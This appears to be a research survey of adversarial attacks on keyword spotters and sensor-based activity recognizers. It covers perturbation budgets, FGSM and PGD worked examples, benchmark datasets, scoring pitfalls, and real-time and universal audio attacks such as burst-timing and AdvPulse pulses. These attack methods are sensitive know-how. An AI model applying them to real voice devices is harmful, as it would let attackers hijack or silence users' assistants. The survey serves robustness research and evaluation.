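# Adversarial robustness of keyword spotting and activity recognition from sensor streams

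## How the two tasks work and how their signals can be perturbed

Keyword spotting detects a small set of spoken words in continuous audio, usually on a small device. Its best-known use is detecting the wake word that activates a voice assistant, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Activity recognition infers what a person is doing (walking, sitting, climbing stairs) from the motion sensors in a phone, watch or other worn device. Fitness trackers and health monitors rely on it. Both tasks use similar software, in which a small neural network repeatedly classifies the last second or two of signal for as long as the device is on.

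Both kinds of network share a weakness that researchers first studied in image classifiers. A small, carefully chosen change to the signal can make the network give a wrong answer even though a person would still hear the same word or recognize the same movement. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. A noisy kitchen or a loose watch strap can cause the same mistakes unintentionally.

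### From one second of sound to a detection

In the "Hey Siri" detector that Apple describes, the microphone produces 16,000 numbers a second, each the height of the sound wave at one instant. Sending all of them to a server would stream the owner's conversations to the cloud all day and drain the battery, as *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) explains. The spotter therefore runs on the device and starts the larger system only when it detects the keyword.

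One second of audio sampled at 16 kHz contains 16,000 samples. The software first cuts it into short overlapping frames, commonly 400 samples (25 milliseconds) long with a new frame every 160 samples, which gives 98 frames. A Fourier transform then computes the energy at each frequency in each frame. The software adds up this energy in a few dozen bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. The logarithms of these sums are the log-mel features. With 40 bands, the second of audio is reduced from 16,000 numbers to 98 × 40 = 3,920.

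In *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021) found that the systems they reviewed used between 20 and 128 frequency bands, and that the number hardly affected accuracy unless the bands were very coarse. Because each feature is the logarithm of a band's energy, doubling that energy adds the same amount to the feature whether the band was loud or nearly silent. A faint sound in a quiet band can therefore change the features as much as a loud sound in a loud band.

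The network takes the features and returns one score per class, and the scores add up to 1. In an example from López-Espejo and colleagues, the four classes are "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise, and the network gives "left" a score of 0.8 for a recording of that word. These networks are tiny by current standards. Apple's first detector for the phone's low-power processor had five layers of 32 units. It took in only 0.2 seconds of sound at a time, and a further calculation added up its scores across the whole phrase.

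Scores jitter from one window to the next (a window is the stretch of recent signal used for one prediction), so most systems average the last few scores and compare the average with a threshold. With a three-window average and a threshold of 0.75, scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 average 0.8 and wake the device, but a single 0.9 between two scores of 0.1 averages 0.37 and does not. After a detection, the system usually ignores further ones for a short time so that it doesn't count the same spoken word again in overlapping windows.

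Commercial systems add more checks. On iPhones, a small detector runs all the time and wakes the main processor, where a larger network scores the same sound again. A later account from Apple also describes a test of whether the voice belongs to the device's owner, and models that judge whether the whole utterance was meant for the assistant. An attacker has to get past every stage to wake the phone, but can keep it asleep by making any one stage reject the user's speech.

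### From movement to a label

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes and a gyroscope measures rotation about three, so each combined reading has six numbers. At 50 readings a second, a two-second window holds 100 readings, or 600 numbers. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a function that takes a window as a table, with one row per time step and one column per channel, and returns one label from a fixed list.

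Before windowing, the software usually filters out high-frequency noise and standardizes each channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts accelerations and rotation rates on a common scale. The network then scores every activity on the list for each window, and the activity with the highest score becomes the label. Some systems also reduce the window to summary features before classifying it. Darvishi (2026) describes a gesture recognizer in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* that reduces 375 accelerometer values to 33 features, such as average strength and dominant frequencies, before a small network classifies them.

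Researchers often state the size of an attack's perturbation in standardized units, where a change of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. On an accelerometer axis with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second squared, that is a physical change of 0.3 metres per second squared, about 3 percent of gravity. On a channel that barely varies, the same 0.1 might be smaller than the sensor's noise.

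An activity recognizer labels every window, so a perturbation can cause an error at any time, whereas a wake-word detector correctly reports nothing nearly all the time.

### What a stream adds

Much of the research on both tasks classifies isolated clips, one word or one window at a time. Real devices process a continuous stream, normally in overlapping windows, because without overlap a word could be split between two windows and score too low in both. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), which tests wake-word detection with a pretrained speech recognizer, uses a 1.5-second window that moves forward 0.1 seconds at a time, so each audio sample falls in 15 windows.

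Neighbouring windows share most of their samples, so one short burst of interference can disturb 15 predictions. But the burst sits at a different place in each window, and a pattern that fools the network at the end of a window may do nothing in the middle. The overlap also prevents the attacker from designing a separate perturbation for each window.

A streaming system also has to decide before it knows what comes next. López-Espejo and colleagues note that many keyword spotters use less audio from after the current moment than from before it, because waiting for more would delay the response. An attacker perturbing a live stream has even less information, because they must choose the perturbation before the sound it will alter has been made.

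Memory and power are scarce. MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, says networks in this class are typically under 100 kilobytes. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) reports measurements for one wake-word detector on an 80 MHz microcontroller. The detector used 15.4 kilobytes of working memory and took about 370 milliseconds to process each one-second window, with a new window due every 500 milliseconds. Computing the audio features took 361 of those 370 milliseconds and running the network took 9. A defence that runs the network ten times on the same features would therefore just fit within the 500 milliseconds, but one that computes the features twice, from two versions of the waveform, would make the device fall behind the stream.

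A detector must also stay silent when no one says the wake phrase. Apple tests its detector on thousands of hours of podcasts and other speech without the phrase, in order to measure false-alarm rates as low as one a week. The detector produces a score about every hundredth of a second, or some 60 million scores a week, and at most one burst of them may cross the threshold by mistake. Research systems can have far more false alarms. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) tested command spotters meant for drones on real recordings and found 25 to 50 false alarms an hour on environmental sounds, compared with about one an hour on rotor noise alone. The spotters had been trained with rotor noise but not with knocks, alarms or traffic, and adding such sounds to the training roughly halved the false alarms.

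Because Apple's detector processes a continuous stream, it can also respond to near misses. If a score falls just short of the threshold, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, on the assumption that the user will try again. This helps people in noisy rooms, but it would presumably also help an attacker whose first sound scored just below the threshold.

### Measuring a perturbation

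If x is the clean signal and x′ is the signal the model receives, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. Researchers set a budget, which is the largest perturbation they allow, and a norm for measuring it. Without this limit, an attacker could replace the signal with a recording of another word, which would prove nothing about the model.

Most of the work measures perturbations with one of three norms. The l0 norm counts how many samples changed. The l2 norm measures total size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. For the perturbation δ = (0, 3, −4, 0), the norms are 2, 5 and 4. An l0 budget suits an attacker or a fault that corrupts a few readings badly, while an l-infinity budget suits an attacker who may alter every sample a little.

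Converting between norms needs care because the windows are long. If each of n samples can change by up to ε, the l2 norm of the perturbation can reach ε√n. That is about 24ε for a motion window of 600 numbers and about 126ε for one second of audio sampled at 16 kHz.

Audio researchers often use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, which is 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels. At 20 dB the perturbation's l2 norm is a tenth of the signal's, and at 40 dB it is a hundredth. An SNR budget scales with the loudness of the speech, unlike a fixed l-infinity budget. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), an attack on speech recognition, kept the SNR close to 20 dB for every perturbation, but the largest change still averaged between 0.034 and 0.063, depending on the recordings.

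Perturbation budgets also need to be in the same units before they can be compared. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) sets an l-infinity budget of 30, almost certainly counted in steps of 16-bit audio, which runs to about 32,000 either way. If so, the budget is roughly 0.0009 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, just below the values from 0.001 to 0.02 that *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tries on speech recognizers.

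Perturbations within budgets of that size can be enough to defeat a model. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes attacks that cut speaker recognition accuracy to almost zero without changing any sample by more than 0.001. However, speaker recognition is a different task from keyword spotting, and the attackers had full knowledge of the model.

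### One gradient step, then many

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, within a set limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Attackers usually find one by adapting the method used to train the network. Training computes how the loss, a measure of the network's error, changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each number in the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

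The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every sample moves by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

An attack on a two-input classifier can be worked out by hand. Let a and b be the levels in two frequency bands, and let the classifier report the keyword when the score z = 3a − 2b is above zero. The clean input is a = 0.5, b = 0.6, so z = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and the classifier correctly reports the keyword. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^−z), the gradient is about −1.28 for a and +0.85 for b. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers a and raises b by the same amount, ε. With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.4, 0.7) and the score is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the classifier no longer reports the keyword.

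This worked well because the score is a straight-line function of the inputs, which is not true of real networks. Adding one bend, of the kind a common network unit produces, changes the score to z = 3a − 2b + 6 · max(0, b − 0.63). The extra term is zero at the clean input, so the score and the gradient there are unchanged. FGSM therefore moves the input to (0.4, 0.7) again, but this point is past the bend, so z = 0.22 and the attack fails.

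Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. If a step leaves the budget, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection" in its name. With steps of 0.02 and the same budget of 0.1:

| Step | a | b | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
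| 4 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.04 |

After the second step the gradient for b changes sign, so b reverses direction and stays near the bend while a keeps falling. The fifth step removes the keyword. A sixth step would lower a to 0.38, which is outside the budget, so the projection would return it to 0.40.

Attacks on real audio follow the same pattern with thousands of inputs. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* uses a step of one twenty-fifth of the budget, so a sample needs at least 25 steps to move from its clean value to the limit. Framing, the Fourier transform and the logarithm are all smooth enough to differentiate, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the network's score with respect to individual audio samples. An attacker may also perturb the log-mel features directly. This is easier, but because neighbouring frames share samples, there may be no sound that produces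 exactly the altered features.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can use the same method, but with steps that lower the loss for the chosen label. This could make unrelated speech trigger a wake-word detector.

PGD is a search, so it can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Ruling out adversarial examples requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

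### Why random noise usually does less harm

If each input to the earlier linear classifier independently moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score is equally likely to change by −0.5, −0.1, +0.1 or +0.5. Only the −0.5 change is enough to make the classifier miss the keyword, and an attacker produces it every time by choosing the directions.

The attacker's advantage over random noise is modest with two inputs, but it grows with the length of the signal. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with every weight of the same size w. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by nεw. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically change it by √n · εw. The attacker's effect is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 24 for the motion window and 126 for the second of audio. A factor of 126 is 42 dB, so by this estimate a designed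 perturbation at 40 dB SNR, with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, would do as much harm as random noise slightly louder than the speech.

Real keyword spotters don't quite match this model because a network is only approximately linear, and only near the clean input. The factor is also smaller when the weights are unequal and the budget is l-infinity. Real noise is less random than coin flips. Other people's speech has its energy in the same frequency bands and rhythms as a keyword, and can impair detection far more than a hiss at the same SNR.

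A fair comparison of perturbations has to hold their size fixed and vary only their kind, since otherwise an attack may look powerful only because it is loud. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) does this for speech models by setting random noise, babble, a competing talker and PGD perturbations to the same target SNRs, from 0 to 40 dB.

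### What the attacker knows and can reach

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. White-box tests show how the model fares in the worst case, and anyone who can extract the software from a device may come close to having this knowledge. In a proper white-box test, the attacker also knows about any defence, which makes the attack adaptive. NIST observes that defences in this field have a history of passing weak tests and then failing against stronger attacks.

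A black-box attacker can only query the model or build a substitute for it. An attacker who queries the model estimates the gradient from how the scores change when the input changes slightly, or, if the model returns only labels, searches along the boundary between labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who builds a substitute runs a white-box attack on it and then uses the result against the target model. The attack often transfers because different networks trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

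An attacker who knows less about the model usually needs a larger perturbation to succeed. In one speaker-verification study, the perturbation budget is 30 for the white-box attack and 160 for the black-box attack.

The attacker can also either tailor a perturbation to one input or look for a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that works on many inputs. To find a universal perturbation, the attacker optimizes the same δ over a collection of recordings. It generally has to be larger than a tailored one. On a stream, it is often the only practical kind, because the attacker can compute it in advance and play it without knowing which word is coming. It must still work, however, when it starts a few tenths of a second early or late.

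Physical access is a separate matter from knowledge. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) classifies attacks on speech systems by both, and its table includes white-box attacks that people carried out through the air and black-box attacks that never left the computer. With digital access, the attacker edits the samples themselves, each one exactly as the gradient prescribes. This is the setting of most experiments, and on a real device it would take malicious software somewhere between the sensor and the model. (Altering the data from which the model learns, known as poisoning, is a different threat.)

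An attacker without digital access to a keyword spotter can play the perturbation through a loudspeaker. The room adds echoes, the microphone responds more strongly to some frequencies than others, and the perturbation arrives at an unknown moment and volume, so a pattern that depends on exact sample values may stop working. The standard remedy is to optimize the perturbation for the average result over many simulated rooms and delays, which tends to make it louder. The equivalent attack on a motion sensor uses vibration to shake the device or the sensor inside it. This gives the attacker much coarser control, because one vibration reaches all the axes together and the attacker cannot set the 600 numbers in a window individually.

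## Datasets and measures used to test robustness

Researchers test attacks and defences for both tasks mostly on a few public datasets.

| Dataset | People | Classes | Sampling rate | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands v1 (2017) | 1,881 | 30 words | 16 kHz | 64,727 clips of up to one second |
| Speech Commands v2 (2018) | 2,618 | 35 words | 16 kHz | 105,829 clips of up to one second |
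| Free Spoken Digit Dataset | 6 | 10 digits | 8 kHz | 3,000 clips with the silence trimmed off |
| UCI HAR (2012) | 30 | 6 activities | 50 Hz | 10,299 windows from a phone at the waist |
| HAPT (2015) | 30 | 6 activities, 6 changes of posture | 50 Hz | Continuous signals from a phone at the waist |
| PAMAP2 (2012) | 9 | 18 activities | 100 Hz | Continuous signals from wrist, chest and ankle |
| REALDISP (2014) | 17 | 33 exercises | 50 Hz | Continuous signals from nine sensors, some of them displaced |

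### Spoken words

Google's Speech Commands is the usual dataset for testing keyword spotting. Warden (*Speech Commands*, 2018) wanted recordings like those a real device would make, so volunteers spoke into their own phones and laptops, alone in a room with the door closed. A web page showed them a random word and recorded for 1.5 seconds. Software then kept the loudest one-second stretch, which usually put the word in the middle. Paid workers typed the word they heard, and Warden dropped every clip where their answer didn't match the label.

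The standard task has 12 classes. Ten are commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), one is "unknown word", and one is "silence". The 35-class task gives each word in version 2 its own class. It has no class for noise or unfamiliar words, so an attack can only turn one listed word into another. Other experiments use only the digits. The Wolfram Data Repository's *Spoken Digit Commands* contains 11,000 digit clips from version 1, and no speaker appears in both the training and test sets.

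Speech Commands also includes several minute-long noise recordings. Some were recorded in noisy places, such as near running water or machinery, and the rest are computer-generated. The "silence" clips are one-second pieces of these recordings. Developers also mix background noise into the speech during training. If they take it from the same files, a test with those files only measures how well the model handles noise it was trained on.

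The Free Spoken Digit Dataset is much smaller. *Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD)*, a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, lists six speakers who each recorded every digit 50 times. The version TensorFlow distributes has five speakers and 2,500 recordings, so two papers that name this dataset may have used different data. With so few speakers, a high score doesn't show that a model would work for a new one.

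### Worn sensors

*A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2013) describes UCI HAR, for which 30 volunteers wore a Samsung phone at the waist and followed a script of about three minutes. They stood, sat, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. Each person did this twice, first with the phone fixed to the left side of the belt and then with the phone where they preferred it. The researchers filtered out frequencies above 20 Hz and cut the signal into 2.56-second windows of 128 readings, each overlapping the next by half. They chose that length to capture about two steps even at a slow walking pace.

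The filter would largely remove a perturbation that alternates between up and down at every reading, because its frequency is 25 Hz. An attacker who edits the published windows avoids this by adding the perturbation after the filter.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Smartphone-Based Recognition of Human Activities and Postural Transitions* (2015), or HAPT, is an updated release that includes the raw signals and the start and end of every activity, so researchers can run a recognizer over a continuous recording and choose where to place windows. HAPT also labels six changes of posture, such as standing to sitting, which are brief and so produce few windows. In the version that Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) prepared for *HARENA*, a benchmark of activity recognizers on 29 datasets, the most common class has about 100 times as many windows as the rarest. An attack could make a model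 miss every example of a rare class while barely lowering its overall accuracy.

For the PAMAP2 dataset, nine people wore motion sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle, plus a heart-rate monitor, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring* (2012). All followed a protocol of 12 activities, and some did optional ones such as playing soccer. Burzer and colleagues found that three papers divided these recordings into windows of different lengths (1.28, 4 and 5.12 seconds), which makes even scores on clean data hard to compare.

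REALDISP is the only one of these datasets made to study misplaced sensors. In *Dealing with the Effects of Sensor Displacement in Wearable Activity Recognition* (2014), Banos, Toth and colleagues describe how 17 people exercised in a gym with nine sensors strapped to their limbs and back. On the first run, each person attached three of the sensors without being shown exactly where they belonged. On the second, an instructor put all nine in their intended positions. The instructor also recorded three of the people with sensors deliberately shifted or turned.

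These displacements can change the signal far more than a typical attack does. Tang (2026) counts in *REFIT* 24 ways to strap a box-shaped sensor back on with its sides aligned to the body. Turning it by 180 degrees reverses the sign of two axes. If gravity lies along one of them, that axis's reading changes from +9.8 to −9.8 metres per second squared, even though the wearer's movement is the same.

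### Scoring an attack

Accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker perturbs them. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), for instance, reports it alongside ordinary accuracy for attacks that can change each value by up to 0.1. Other papers report the attack success rate, which is calculated in two ways.

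An attack's success rate depends on which clips are counted. Suppose a keyword spotter gets 880 of 1,000 clean clips right, an attack makes it fail on 440 of those, and the 120 it already got wrong stay wrong. Accuracy under attack is 44 percent. The attack success rate is 50 percent if it covers only the 880 clips the model originally got right, and 56 percent if it covers all 1,000 and counts the 120 earlier mistakes as successes. By the second definition, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 12 percent. When the attacker wants a particular wrong label, only that label counts as a success, so the rate is usually lower.

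Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change in the predicted label within the perturbation budget. It may understate robustness, because a proof can fail even when no perturbation within the budget would change the label. Accuracy under attack may overstate robustness, since an attack can miss adversarial examples. If a keyword spotter had 44 percent accuracy under attack and 30 percent certified accuracy at the same budget, its true robust accuracy would be between 30 and 44 percent.

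For a wake-word detector, the usual measures are the miss rate (the share of keywords it fails to detect) and the number of false alarms per hour. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. López-Espejo and colleagues suggest choosing the detector that misses the fewest keywords at a fixed, low rate of false alarms, such as one an hour. An attack can worsen either measure, so a fair test should set the threshold on clean audio, keep it fixed during the attack and report both measures.

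### False alarms on a stream

A useless keyword detector can have the same accuracy as a working one. López-Espejo and colleagues give an example with ten words, two of which are keywords. A detector that never responds is right 80 percent of the time, and so is a working detector that finds one keyword, misses the other, and raises one false alarm.

The 12-class Speech Commands test uses equal numbers of clips from each class, so five-sixths of the clips contain a command, whereas a device in a living room almost never hears one. The test also has too few clips without a command to measure rare false alarms. Version 2 has about 390 test clips per command, so a balanced test has about 780 clips of silence and unknown words. A spotter that makes one decision every half second makes 7,200 an hour, so one false alarm in 780 clips would mean about nine an hour, before any averaging over windows.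 Even with no false alarms on the 780 clips, the 95 percent upper confidence bound would be about 28 an hour.

The clips are also easier than a stream because the word is usually in the middle. In a stream, many windows contain the end of one word and the start of another. Warden's baseline model had 88.2 percent accuracy on the clips, but on a ten-minute stream it detected only 49 percent of the words, 46 percent with the right label and 3 percent with the wrong one. It had no false alarms, but ten minutes is too short to measure a rate of one an hour or less.

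Clip accuracy can still help rank models. López-Espejo and colleagues found in their experiments that it correlated strongly with a score better suited to rare keywords. Some researchers join Speech Commands clips into longer streams with fewer keywords, but each group does so differently.

### Testing on people the model has already seen

Activity-recognition scores can be too high when researchers cut recordings into overlapping windows and then divide the windows at random, because this puts nearly identical data into the training and test sets. If each window overlaps the next by half and 70 percent of the windows are used for training, about 91 percent of test windows have at least one neighbour in the training set. About 49 percent have both neighbours there, so the model has trained on every reading in those test windows.

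Removing the overlap doesn't fully solve the problem, because people walk differently and wear their sensors in different positions. In *A benchmark of data stream classification for human activity recognition* (2020), Khannouz and Glatard cut REALDISP into non-overlapping one-second windows and then shuffled them together. A model tested this way has usually already learned from other seconds of the same person doing the same exercise.

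Overlap between training and test data can inflate scores substantially. Burzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing it lowered accuracy by an average of ten percentage points. In their own benchmark, scores fell by a median of 15 points on people the models had not seen, about three times the typical difference between network designs. The official UCI HAR split avoids this problem by assigning all of each person's data to either training or testing (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, 2012).

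A random split probably also distorts robustness results. A model tends to be more confident about windows that resemble its training data, so an attacker may need a larger perturbation to change its prediction. A universal perturbation can seem more effective than it is if the attacker computes and tests it on windows from the same people.

### Comparing perturbation sizes

Neither task appears to have a shared attack benchmark with fixed budgets, at least in papers from 2025 and 2026. Burzer and colleagues review benchmarks for activity recognition, which measure things like accuracy on new people. For adversarial robustness, they point to RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers. Each paper therefore uses its own budget, so readers have to convert between units to compare results.

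Take a one-second clip at 16 kHz, with sample values between −1 and 1 and a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1. RMS is the square root of the average squared sample, a standard measure of loudness. If an attacker changes every sample by 0.001, up or down, the l-infinity size of the perturbation is 0.001. The other sizes follow from the number of samples:

- l2 size of the perturbation: 0.001 × √16,000 ≈ 0.126
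- l2 size of the clip: 0.1 × √16,000 ≈ 12.6
- SNR: 20 · log₁₀(12.6 / 0.126) = 40 dB

Clip length affects the perturbation's l2 size but cancels out of the SNR. A half-second clip at 8 kHz has 4,000 samples, so the same change to each sample gives an l2 size of only 0.063. The SNR does depend on the clip's loudness. If the one-second clip had an RMS level of 0.01, the same perturbation would have an SNR of 20 dB.

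An SNR can also be converted into a typical change per sample. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a defence for speech recognizers, uses perturbations at an SNR of 22 dB in training and 27 dB in testing. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, these correspond to RMS changes of about 0.008 and 0.0045. For the same clip, the l-infinity budgets of 0.001 to 0.02 in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* correspond to SNRs from 40 down to 14 dB, if every sample changes by the full budget.

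The SNR does not determine the largest change to any one sample. An attacker could put the whole l2 size of 0.126 into a single sample, and the SNR would still be 40 dB, but the listener might hear a click. Similarly, if a word fills only half the clip and the perturbation fills all of it, the average SNR may be high even though the perturbation is plainly audible in the silence.

Some audio papers instead report a peak-relative level in decibels, 20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|), which compares the largest change with the largest sample. If the example clip peaks at 0.5, a change of 0.001 is −54 dB on this scale. A negative level means the perturbation is quieter than the speech, and a lower level means a smaller perturbation, the reverse of SNR. Reading −54 dB as an SNR of 54 dB would make the perturbation seem five times smaller than it is. The single-sample click has a peak-relative level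 of −12 dB, which shows how concentrated it is.

For motion data, readers have to multiply a budget in standardized units by each channel's standard deviation to get the physical change. If a paper leaves out the standard deviations, readers can't judge whether a vibration or a loose strap could cause a change of that size. Burzer and colleagues recalculate the standard deviations for each group of training participants, so a budget of 0.1 means slightly different physical changes within the same experiment.

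If an altered signal is expressed in physical units, readers can also check whether the sensor could have recorded it. One of the accelerometers in each PAMAP2 unit measures from −16 g to +16 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity) with 13 bits, so its 8,192 levels are about 0.004 g apart. An attack that depends on much smaller changes may fail because the sensor rounds them away.

Even in physical units, SNR can be misleading for motion data because gravity counts as part of the signal. A perturbation of 0.01 g gives an SNR of 40 dB on the accelerometer of a motionless phone, although it is larger than any real movement in the window.

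## An attack on a voice command while it is being spoken

Early attacks on keyword spotters altered finished recordings. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) added faint noise to Speech Commands clips so that a small network with 90 percent accuracy mistook one command for another. The black-box attack used only the network's score for each word.

The attack searches for the noise with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and selection. It starts with many copies of the clip, each with random noise on some samples. The network scores every copy, and the algorithm is more likely to pick copies with a high score for the attacker's chosen word as parents. Each new copy mixes samples from two parents, with an occasional random change. The search stops when the network outputs the chosen word, or after 500 rounds. The noise affects only the lowest 8 of each sample's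 16 bits, so no sample changes by more than about 0.008 on the scale from −1 to 1. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, the SNR is therefore at least 22 dB.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 500 clips, targeting nine wrong words for each, and succeeded in 87 percent of the 4,500 attempts. When any wrong word counted as a success, the attack always worked. They then asked 23 people to label 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners chose the original word 89 percent of the time and the attacker's word 0.6 percent of the time. There is no matching figure for unaltered clips, so it is unclear how many of the remaining mistakes the noise caused.

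The method doesn't work on live speech. Every round of the search scores the complete clip, and a typical attack took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. A faster computer wouldn't be enough, because the noise covers the beginning of the word but the search can't start until the word has ended.

Computing time is now almost no obstacle. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network that produces an altered clip in a single pass, in 6.7 milliseconds. Against a Speech Commands classifier with 98.4 percent accuracy, it caused some error in 96.6 percent of clips and the error the attacker chose in 77.7 percent. These rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that have a fixed waveform budget, because this attack limits the change in an audio codec's compressed representation,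 not in the sound wave. Bhattacharya and colleagues present the attack as suited to live streams, but it still needs the whole one-second clip as input.

### Knowing the past and changing the future

Someone attacking a voice command as it is spoken can record only what the speaker has already said, and can add sound only to what comes next. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, built their attack around this restriction. An attacker who acts at the start of a word can disturb any part of it but doesn't know which word it is. An attacker who waits hears more of the word but has less of it left to disturb, and has none left once the word ends.

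In mathematical terms, the clip is a series of samples x₁, …, xₙ, and the attacker uses a function g to choose the perturbation at each time t:

δₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ₋d₋₁) for t > d + 1, and δₜ = 0 before that.

Here d is the delay, in samples, from computing and playing the perturbation. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification.

In a simple example, each clip has two samples. Half of all clips are (1, 0.2) and the other half are (−1, −0.2), and the network detects the keyword as long as the second sample is between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker can change the second sample by up to 0.4. Raising 0.2 to 0.6 removes the keyword, but raising −0.2 to 0.2 does not, so an attacker who hasn't heard any of the clip must guess whether to raise or lower the second sample, and succeeds half the time. With no delay (d = 0), the attacker hears the first sample, knows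 which direction to choose, and always succeeds. With a delay of one sample, the attacker hears the first sample too late to use it and must guess again.

Real speech is less predictable than this, but the first tenth of a second of a word still rules out some commands and makes the rest of the sound somewhat easier to predict.

### Imitating an offline attack

An attacker could train g by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. But the reward arrives only at the end of the word and doesn't identify which earlier actions helped. Gong and colleagues instead ran an offline attack, which they call the expert, on complete recordings and trained a network to imitate that attack.

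The perturbation is limited to five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long. Every sample in a burst has the same fixed value, so the attacker decides only when to play the bursts. The bursts are short and loud because very faint noise would be unlikely to survive the trip from a loudspeaker to a microphone.

The expert finds the five times by differential evolution. It keeps ten candidate sets of times and makes new candidates by adding differences between existing ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the network's score for the spoken word further. The search runs for 75 rounds and takes about 750 queries to the target network per clip. The training data covered more than 20,000 clips, which required about 15 million queries, all made before the live attack began.

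The imitating network receives 160 new samples every 0.01 seconds. Convolutional layers extract features from them, and recurrent layers combine these features with a summary of the sound so far. The network then updates its estimate of the five times that the expert would choose for the complete clip. If the estimated time for the next burst is now or earlier, the attacker's device plays the burst immediately.

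The device can't take back a burst if a later estimate turns out better. In one example that Gong and colleagues plot, the estimates changed sharply once the word began and settled about halfway through it. By then, the device had already emitted three of the five bursts.

### How much the live attack lost

The target was a small convolutional network that recognized ten keywords with 88.7 percent accuracy. Alzantot and colleagues had attacked a network of the same design. An attack counted as successful if it changed the network's classification. With the bursts at full amplitude, the expert succeeded on 90.5 percent of clips and the live attack on 43.5 percent. On recordings outside the network's training data, the live attack succeeded 42.2 percent of the time. At most of the lower amplitudes, its success rate was between 30 and 50 percent of the expert's.

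The timing errors suggest that this gap arises mainly because the network imitates the expert poorly, rather than because it can't hear the rest of the command. The live attack played its bursts an average of 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times, and the error was still 0.1091 seconds when the network received the complete clip before answering. Imitating the expert is difficult partly because it uses differential evolution, which is random and can give different answers for the same clip.

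An error of 0.11 seconds is large for a one-second clip. If the expert's five burst times were chosen uniformly at random over the second, always guessing each burst's average position would give an error of about 0.13 seconds. Gong and colleagues show that the live attack clearly outperforms random noise, but comparing it with a fixed schedule of bursts would have been a harder test of whether listening helped.

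The bursts were also loud. At an amplitude of 1, the five bursts have an SNR of about −7 dB against a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, so they contain more energy than the speech. Even at an amplitude of 0.1 (an SNR of about 13 dB), they are audible, and Gong and colleagues compare them to the buzzing of a loudspeaker. They mixed the noise into the recordings digitally instead of playing it through a loudspeaker in a room and recording it with a microphone.

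### A pulse that works at any moment

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by preparing a sound that works whenever it starts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, designed half-second pulses that turn one command into another of the attacker's choice. Their white-box attack optimizes each pulse over many recordings and random positions, to minimize the average of

L(f(x + δ shifted by τ), chosen word) + α‖δ‖₂

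over recordings x and delays τ, where L is the loss, f is the network and α sets the penalty for loudness. For a half-second pulse in a one-second clip, τ ranges from 0 to 0.5 seconds. Another term in the loss makes the pulse resemble birdsong, which people might take for a phone notification. For attacks through the air, the training also simulates room echoes, background noise and the limits of loudspeakers.

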